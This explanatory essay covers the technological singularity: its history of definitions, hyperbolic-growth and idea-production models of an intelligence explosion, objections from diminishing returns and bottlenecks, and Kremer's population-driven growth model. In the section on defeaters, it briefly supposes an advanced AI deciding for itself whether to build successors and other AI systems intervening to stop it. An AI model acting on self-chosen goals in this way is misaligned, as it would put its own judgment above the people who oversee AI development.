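# The technological singularity: whether AI will change society irreversibly this century, and how likely experts think it is

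## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence changes society so quickly and deeply that it could not go back to what it was before. The hypothesis people debate today has three parts: AI causes the change, the change is irreversible, and it happens by 2100. Someone can accept one part and reject another. For example, a historian might agree that AI will permanently change working life but expect this to take two hundred years.

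Opinion on the hypothesis divides roughly four ways. Some AI researchers expect AI systems to build better AI systems until years of progress take only months. Some economists think world output could grow by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Others expect large changes spread over decades, as with electricity. A fourth group is more concerned about slowing productivity growth. Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), and many writers use several at once.

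### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. The trend seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as they knew them could not continue. Ulam gave the subject one sentence, which contains no date, no cause apart from the acceleration itself, and no mention of thinking machines. Just before it, he quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science, so the two men may have been thinking of cultural change as much as technological change.

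The British statistician Irving John Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, though no one did, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

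*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2016), traces the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and its wider circulation to an essay Vinge wrote ten years later. That essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware.

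Vinge expected upheaval because superhuman minds would work so much faster than ours. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which works only through trial in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running the same experiments at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He chose the word "singularity" because this would be a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of new technology.

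Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious. They would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. Hardware did not level off then, and computing power has kept rising.

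Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the word. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defines it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). He gave nearly the same definition in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006). Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

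He derived those dates from what he called the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, each stage of biological or technological evolution yields methods that help to build the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of acceleration itself increases. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new method then takes over and growth continues. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that people widely misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We can reproduce roughly that figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade and counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end,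 which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

That sum depends on the doubling, for which the evidence is weak. Kurzweil derived the doubling partly from a list of evolutionary turning points that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted the list best, with the present about halfway along it, which would mean that the acceleration is nearly over. Kurzweil plotted the same points and concluded that the rate of change doubles every ten years. Because the points support both readings, they can hardly settle a date in the 2040s.

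### Three claims that share the name

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, responded to confusion over the term "the singularity" by sorting its users into schools. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives each school a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision |
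| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans would make the future different in kind, beyond any new gadget | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the climb reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

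Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other but the strong ones tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099, assuming that the curve stays smooth even after machines smarter than people take over chip design. If Vinge's strong claim is true, she cannot make that forecast, and if Good's is true, the curve will bend sharply upward long before 2099.

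Although the core claims support one another, each could be true without the others. For example, more scientists and better instruments might keep technology accelerating all century, even if no machine ever became smarter than the people who use it. Forecasters could still make reasonably good predictions during that time.

There can be a limit to prediction even if progress doesn't accelerate. In the simplest model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Once machines pass the human level, the best minds on the planet are no longer human, although progress never sped up. Onlookers would still report a sudden jump, because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own. Prediction can fail even without AI. In another model in the survey, buyers and sellers adjust prices round after round. For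 some patterns of supply and demand, the prices become chaotic, and tiny errors in a forecaster's knowledge of today's market grow exponentially.

An intelligence explosion could begin even if most technology had been standing still. It depends on what AI systems can do for AI research, which has little to do with the past pace of aviation or medicine. Sandberg doubts that long historical curves can support or refute it, so the dispute between Modis and Kurzweil neither strengthens nor weakens Good's argument. People might also be able to predict some results of an explosion, just as someone playing a chess program can safely predict that it will win without foreseeing its moves.

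Authors also differ over scale, sometimes without noticing. Some picture one system or small group getting ahead of everyone else, and others picture the whole economy changing together. The process might run at the speed of computers, hardware development, or human history.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and doubles again in the next 23. At 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, which is much faster but still exponential.

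With hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink and reach zero at a finite date. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Marcus Hutter, 2012) repeats an illustration that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. AIs as good as human researchers take over the work of speeding up computers, and after two years computing speed has doubled. The AIs now think twice as fast, so they do the two years of work needed for the next doubling in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computing speed passes every finite number within four years. After *t* years it is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value, which means it has doubled at two years, quadrupled at three, and grown fortyfold at 3.9.

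That end date is a mathematical singularity, a point in time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for such models. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

where *k* is a constant. With *p* = 0 capability rises in a straight line, with *p* = 1 it rises exponentially, and with any *p* above 1 it grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. (In the example above *p* is 2.) Ord's contribution is to show that this equation hides an intermediate case. If the rate is *A* log *A* instead, capability outruns every exponential and yet stays finite at every date. Starting from 2 it would run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 at equal intervals. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without heading for any singularity in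 the mathematical sense.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and Sandberg says "few, if any" do, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory requires the universe to collapse. A known physical limit on how much information matter can hold allows roughly 10^43 bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre. Ord also shows that a feedback loop with a fixed duration never produces a vertical asymptote, however large the gain from each round. The rounds would have to keep getting shorter, and in Yudkowsky's illustration the twentieth doubling would have to take about two minutes, including the time to build and install the new computers.

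These models can still be useful. Ord argues that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of capability, and that physicists already treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over. World population is an example. Several researchers fitted it to a hyperbola and claimed a good match with the historical record, but since about 1970 it has grown more slowly than the curve predicts. The earlier acceleration was real, but extending the curve to the date when it becomes infinite would have given a badly wrong forecast. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a strict singularity, but adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching them would transform the world anyway. Chalmers similarly defends the name, arguing that the process would be close enough to a mathematical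 singularity to deserve it.

Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written equations in which knowledge and computers speed up each other's growth until both reach infinity at a fixed date. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, quoted by Sandberg, Kurzweil replied that such steep feedback is hard to justify in theory. He suggested that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size. That assumption leads to Ord's intermediate case, in which growth is very rapid but finite. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because he found infinite information improbable.

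His position depends heavily on the assumptions in the model. In Moravec's equations, squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the infinity back. Kurzweil's growth model avoids one only because it assumes that computing resources grow exponentially at a steady rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg could see no clear reason for that assumption, and if growing knowledge also helped to expand the resources, the model would reach infinity in a finite time, as Moravec's does.

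### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Equations like these describe machines or knowledge. To see whether an economy is changing, economists look at output and at productivity, which they measure in two main ways.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a country produces $5 trillion of goods and services in 100 billion hours of work, its labour productivity is $50 an hour. If output rises by 3% the next year and hours rise by 1%, labour productivity grows by about 2%, to about $51 an hour.

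Some of that gain may come from more equipment. Total factor productivity, economists' usual measure of technology, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose the country's stock of machines and buildings grew by 4% in the same year, and that a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income, so capital accounts for a third of 4% and labour for two thirds of 1%. Together they explain 2 points of the 3% growth in output, and total factor productivity grew by the remaining 1%. This matters for AI because a country that builds many data centres can raise its output per hour for a while with little improvement in how well it uses its resources.

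Economists use "falling productivity growth" to mean that productivity is still rising, but more slowly. If growth drops from 2% a year to 1%, output per hour still increases every year, but it takes about 70 years to double instead of 35.

### The working definition

From here on, "singularity" means the hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms society irreversibly. The other sense always appears as "mathematical singularity". Our definition is close to Kurzweil's wording of 2005. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) uses a broader one that also allows robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as causes. Our definition doesn't specify how AI would bring about a singularity. An intelligence explosion might do so, as might explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion.

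It would count as a singularity if AI systems did nearly all research and production, the economy doubled every year or two, and people could no longer go back to running things themselves. Human extinction caused by AI would also count. A machine that outperformed every mathematician would not count if the rest of life went on much as before, although Vinge would have called the arrival of a generally superhuman mind a singularity in itself. It would also not be enough for AI to double the speed of AI research if the speed-up stopped there. A transformation as thorough as electrification would be deep and probably permanent, but it would be too slow to count if it took most of a century.

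The definition is imprecise because nobody has specified how fast the change must be. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was already under way, and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. In Yudkowsky's terms, that is a claim about accelerating change. To meet the working definition of a singularity, society would also have to be unable to undo the change.

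## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is better than any human at designing machines. Since humans were able to design this machine, it can design a better one, which can do the same in turn. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

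Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each successor would be. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the machines could keep improving forever and still be only slightly better than the first. Good also assumed that each machine would build the next one, but it might not want to, or people might stop it. Chalmers addressed both gaps in a paper first published in 2010, which splits the argument into premises so that critics must say which one they reject.

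### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

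Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", so together they imply that superintelligence will arrive unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

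Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

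Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. If they use machine learning, they can probably build a more intelligent system by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Some methods can't be extended in this way. Chalmers points out that getting better at conceiving children wouldn't make the children more intelligent, and that a more exact simulation of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent either. He expects that even a method like these would help researchers find one that can be extended.

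The third premise is Good's argument, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation improves on its maker by at least a fixed ratio, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine and for enough generations, perhaps a hundred. But if the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

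Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, was only a fairly small step above an average person in design ability, yet that was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the example may not be evidence about intelligence at all. These objections undermine Chalmers's evidence but don't show that the thesis is false.

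Chalmers partly answers the point about intelligence with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that ability. It also needs a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning rises with it, scientific reasoning explodes too. Chalmers acknowledges that we don't know how closely such abilities rise together in machines.

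### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or governments might ban the research. He doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If successive improvements run out, for instance, one of his premises is false, and he doesn't call that a defeater.

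Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might realise that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. A single AI+ that wanted to create successors might be enough to start the process, but other existing AI+ systems might be able to stop it. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

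### A growing workforce of automated researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) starts from ordinary research work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper with researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Like other recent versions of the argument, this one doesn't require a machine that surpasses every human at everything.

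The paper concentrates on advances in software, which include better algorithms, training data and research methods. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as when better chips ran better chip-design software. But people still did much of the work, so improved software sped up only part of it. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process.

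The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as capable as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong.

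Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could slow the loop. Each new discovery may take more research than the last. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some processes, such as long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers a company has.

### The condition for acceleration

The growth economist Charles Jones introduced an equation in 1995 that many recent models use to weigh the growing workforce against the growing difficulty of research. Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function:

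d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. With *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. With *λ* = 0.75, it makes progress only 1.68 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

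The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δL*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*). If *β* is 0.5 and software becomes four times as good, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before. With a constant number of human researchers, growth would therefore slow steadily.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Let *C* be the computing power devoted to running them, and define *A* so that doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. Research labour is then *L* = *CA*, and substituting this into the equation gives

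d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*) = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If *C* stays fixed, *δC*^*λ* is a constant, which we can call *k*. This leaves d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, the standard growth equation from the first section, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *p* exceeds 1, or equivalently when *λ* exceeds *β*. Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, is exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

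For *A* to grow at a steady percentage rate, *L*^*λ* has to rise in step with *A*^*β*, so each doubling of research input goes with *r* doublings of software quality. In the automated loop, *r* doublings of quality also mean *r* doublings of the workforce. If *r* is 1.5, each improvement adds more research labour than was needed to produce it, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent called *p* here. Both quantities cross the threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.25.

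Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on *λ* and *β*. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year, then with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5 the first doubling takes 0.64 years and each later doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. The solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)^4, which reaches infinity after four years. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.75, the first doubling takes 0.76 years and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The solution is then *A* = (1 + *t*/4)^4, which keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

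| Years elapsed | *A* when *r* = 1.5 | *A* when *r* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 9.4 |
| 3.6 | 10,000 | 13 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |

In the first year, an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell the two cases apart. The tenth doubling, however, takes about seven weeks in the first case and 3.6 years in the second. When *r* is below 1, software still improves, but automating the research doesn't set off an explosion.

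The derivation has limits. Ord points out that a model in which *A* measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. To apply the same equation to that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in direct proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They also note that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

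### Why each round needs time

In the equation, improvement is continuous, so each advance speeds up research immediately. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. Because of it, a loop with rounds of fixed length never reaches infinity.

If improvements in the faster case in the table took effect only once a year, software quality would rise from 1 to 2, 4.4, 10.7 and then 30 after four years, by which time the continuous model has reached infinity. Growth would still be faster than exponential, since quality would multiply by 2 in the first year and by 2.8 in the fourth. But quality would stay finite, because only a limited number of rounds of improvement fit into any period and each adds a limited amount. The same would be true if rounds took a week or a minute, as long as they never got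 shorter than some minimum length.

In Ord's theorem, growth reaches a mathematical singularity only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains from all the rounds must add up without limit. The rounds in Yudkowsky's illustration meet the first condition because each takes half as long as the last. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their total length grows without limit, so even enormous gains in every round would never produce an infinity. If the rounds shorten slightly faster than that, tiny and shrinking gains can be enough.

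Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can approach zero. A new way of printing chips can take decades to develop, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the rest improved too. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI systems shortened each generation, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

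This result rules out infinity under those conditions, but an intelligence explosion would still be possible. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stopped there, companies would make a decade's worth of progress every year. Ord warns that this could be dangerous even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

The theorem also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date. The standard equation would suggest it was heading for infinity, because any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation is hyperbolic. Ord concludes that measuring returns over a limited period can provide some evidence about an explosion but can't confirm it or rule it out. He suggests that AI companies might have to report their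 generation times as well.

### Does greater intelligence mean better AI research?

Many objections concern the word "intelligence". Toby Walsh (2016), an Australian AI researcher, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Without an agreed scale, it's unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Walsh nevertheless assumes, for the sake of argument, that a reasonable scale exists. Thorstad also grants that machines could have general intelligence, but objects to the claims about growth.

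The strength of Thorstad's evidence depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If so, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially. In chess and Go, however, the gains look linear partly because of the rating system. Elo, the usual rating for chess players, is based on the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Ord argues that it's therefore unclear whether progress in chess has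 been linear or exponential.

The modern version of the argument largely avoids the problem, because it can count how much research the systems do without assigning them a level of intelligence. But this creates a new problem, because a million mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues think this could strengthen their case, because if talent matters that much, making AI systems more capable would add more than the simple model assumes. Research skill might also fail to carry over to other subjects. Recent AI systems have learned mathematics and coding largely from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make such systems excel at tasks a computer can't check.

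Walsh also argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. It has less force against Chan and colleagues, whose loop is fully under way only after AI systems reach expert level at AI research, because running a capable researcher faster, or in many copies, does produce more research.

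Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence. People can learn a particular skill much more easily than they can learn how to learn better. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but this had not led to better deep learning algorithms. Any advances in the algorithms had come from human effort.

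An AI system can take part in the feedback loop of AI improving AI if it is good at the tasks that make up AI research, even if it can't rewrite its own mind. Ord lists early examples, including a system that designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and others that have helped write the code for new AI systems. These examples show that AI can contribute to AI research, but by themselves they don't show that its contributions will compound.

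### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest swim deeper and are warier. Drug research seems to follow this pattern. Each billion dollars of spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chip research shows a similar decline. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity would grow large over many rounds of improvement.

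This is a serious objection to models that omit the decline. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that a system would become easier to improve as it became more intelligent. In the notation above, his model has *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0, so *p* = 2. He supported the assumption with the regular doubling of computing power, which he attributed to roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to keep chips improving had grown about eighteenfold.

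Chan and colleagues, by contrast, include in their model the fact that research gets harder. Their argument is compatible with everything Thorstad says about the pond, because it depends on whether the number of people fishing grows fast enough to make up for the scarcer fish. Suppose software becomes four times as good, which makes the automated workforce four times as large. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by a factor of 2.83 and the harder problems halve it, so growth speeds up by 41%. With the exponents swapped, the larger workforce doubles the growth rate, but the harder problems cut it by nearly two thirds, so growth slows by 29%.

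Falling research productivity in medicine or chip-making can't settle the question, because in those fields the workforce didn't multiply every time the product improved. The answer depends on the value of *r* for AI research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. They accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, since no technology can improve without limit.

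Walsh describes a more severe kind of diminishing returns. If each generation's improvement is only half the size of the last, a system might improve itself infinitely many times and never do more than double its intelligence. Jones's equation can't produce such a ceiling, because with constant exponents growth may slow but never stops. Ord points out that this results from the equation's simple form, and that other equations easily produce ceilings. So when a model of this kind shows progress continuing without limit, the result is partly due to the choice of equation.

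Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against the claim that machines will become as far superior to humans as humans are to mice. Fitting several years of AI progress into a few months would require much less than that, but would still count as an intelligence explosion as the term is used here. Thorstad's argument does less to rule out this smaller explosion.

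### Bottlenecks

The slowest essential part of a process limits its overall speed. If a research project takes ten months and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing, the project still takes at least a month, so it can go at most ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that a rapid and sustained intelligence explosion would require removing every major bottleneck.

In this example, though, the bottleneck still permits a tenfold speed-up, which would compress a year of progress into about five weeks. If half the work resisted automation, research could never go more than twice as fast. The limit therefore depends on how much of the work can't be automated and whether that share keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks remained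 hard to automate. That doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. As they say, there is little data on which tasks will resist it or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Computing power could be a more immediate problem. The derivation above includes the computers that run automated researchers but not those that run their experiments. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they would reduce the computing power needed for training runs and experiments by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, which suggests that experiments might not need to grow so much. But some ideas work only at large scale, so small tests can miss them. Chan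 and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

A shortage of data may slow progress in some fields more than others. At the current pace of progress, AI companies will need more text than the internet can supply after about 2028, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them. In AI research, a system can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the result is better, but in biology it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. Progress in biology could therefore lag well behind an explosion in software.

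Training time is a separate limit. A leading company's training run can last three months or more, and using a million automated researchers doesn't shorten it. Companies can improve a model after its main training without starting again, and more efficient training would let them reach the same level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far these methods can go. A minimum training time would still allow large gains from each run, but it would impose the kind of minimum time between generations that keeps growth finite in Ord's theorem.

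### Physical limits

Exponential growth in nature usually ends when resources run out. Thorstad gives the example of Moore's law. Packing more transistors onto a chip requires more energy and generates more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Walsh adds mathematical limits. Some problems have no general solution a computer can find, and others get harder so fast that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up.

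Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that limits exist, but they disagree about how far away those limits are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring human brains close to the maximum. Walsh agrees that humans probably aren't at the limit, but replies that the limit may not be far above us. Thorstad's examples apply less to an argument based on software, because it holds the stock of computers fixed and assumes only that people will find better ways to use them. The limit for that argument is the most that software can get out of those computers, and nobody knows how close today's systems are to it.

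Ord describes several obstacles that might stop an explosion long before it reached any limit on intelligence itself. Neural networks might use computing power much less efficiently than some unknown alternative. Training data might lack information that people rarely write down. The first system in the chain might have a weakness that its successors inherit and can't repair. An explosion could therefore begin as Good described and stop well short of the superintelligence he expected.

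## The case for explosive economic growth

An intelligence explosion could stay inside AI companies for some time, whereas explosive growth would change the whole economy. Explosive growth here means world output growing by at least 30% a year. Davidson (2021) used this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which assessed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy whether such growth might occur by 2100.

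If output grows 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. Ten years at 30% would make world output almost 14 times as large, an increase that takes 89 years at 3%, the average rate since 1900.

People who think explosive growth is possible point out that growth has already sped up enormously over human history. They argue that growth sped up because larger populations produced more ideas, and that AI could restart this process.

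### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), models this process using two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. If a better plough lets a valley grow more food, more people survive there, until income per person falls back to its old level. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use each one, because a plough design works as well for a million farmers as for a thousand.

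In the model, output is *Y* = *AN*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is population. The exponent *α* is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed and extra farmers have to share it. Income per person is *AN*^(*α*−1), and population adjusts until that income is just enough for people to replace themselves. That makes *N*^(1−*α*) proportional to *A*. Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate of 1 − *α*, land's share of output. With that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

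If *g* is each person's research productivity, technology grows at the rate *gN*. The growth rate of population is then

(d*N*/d*t*)/*N* = *gN*/(1−*α*)

A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of 2 in the standard growth equation.

The historical estimates in Kremer's paper show world population doubling in less and less time. It was about 425 million in 1500 and took 300 years to reach 900 million. It doubled again by 1920, after 120 years, and again by 1970, after 50. Annual population growth rose from about 0.0003% a million years ago, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 2% in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion.

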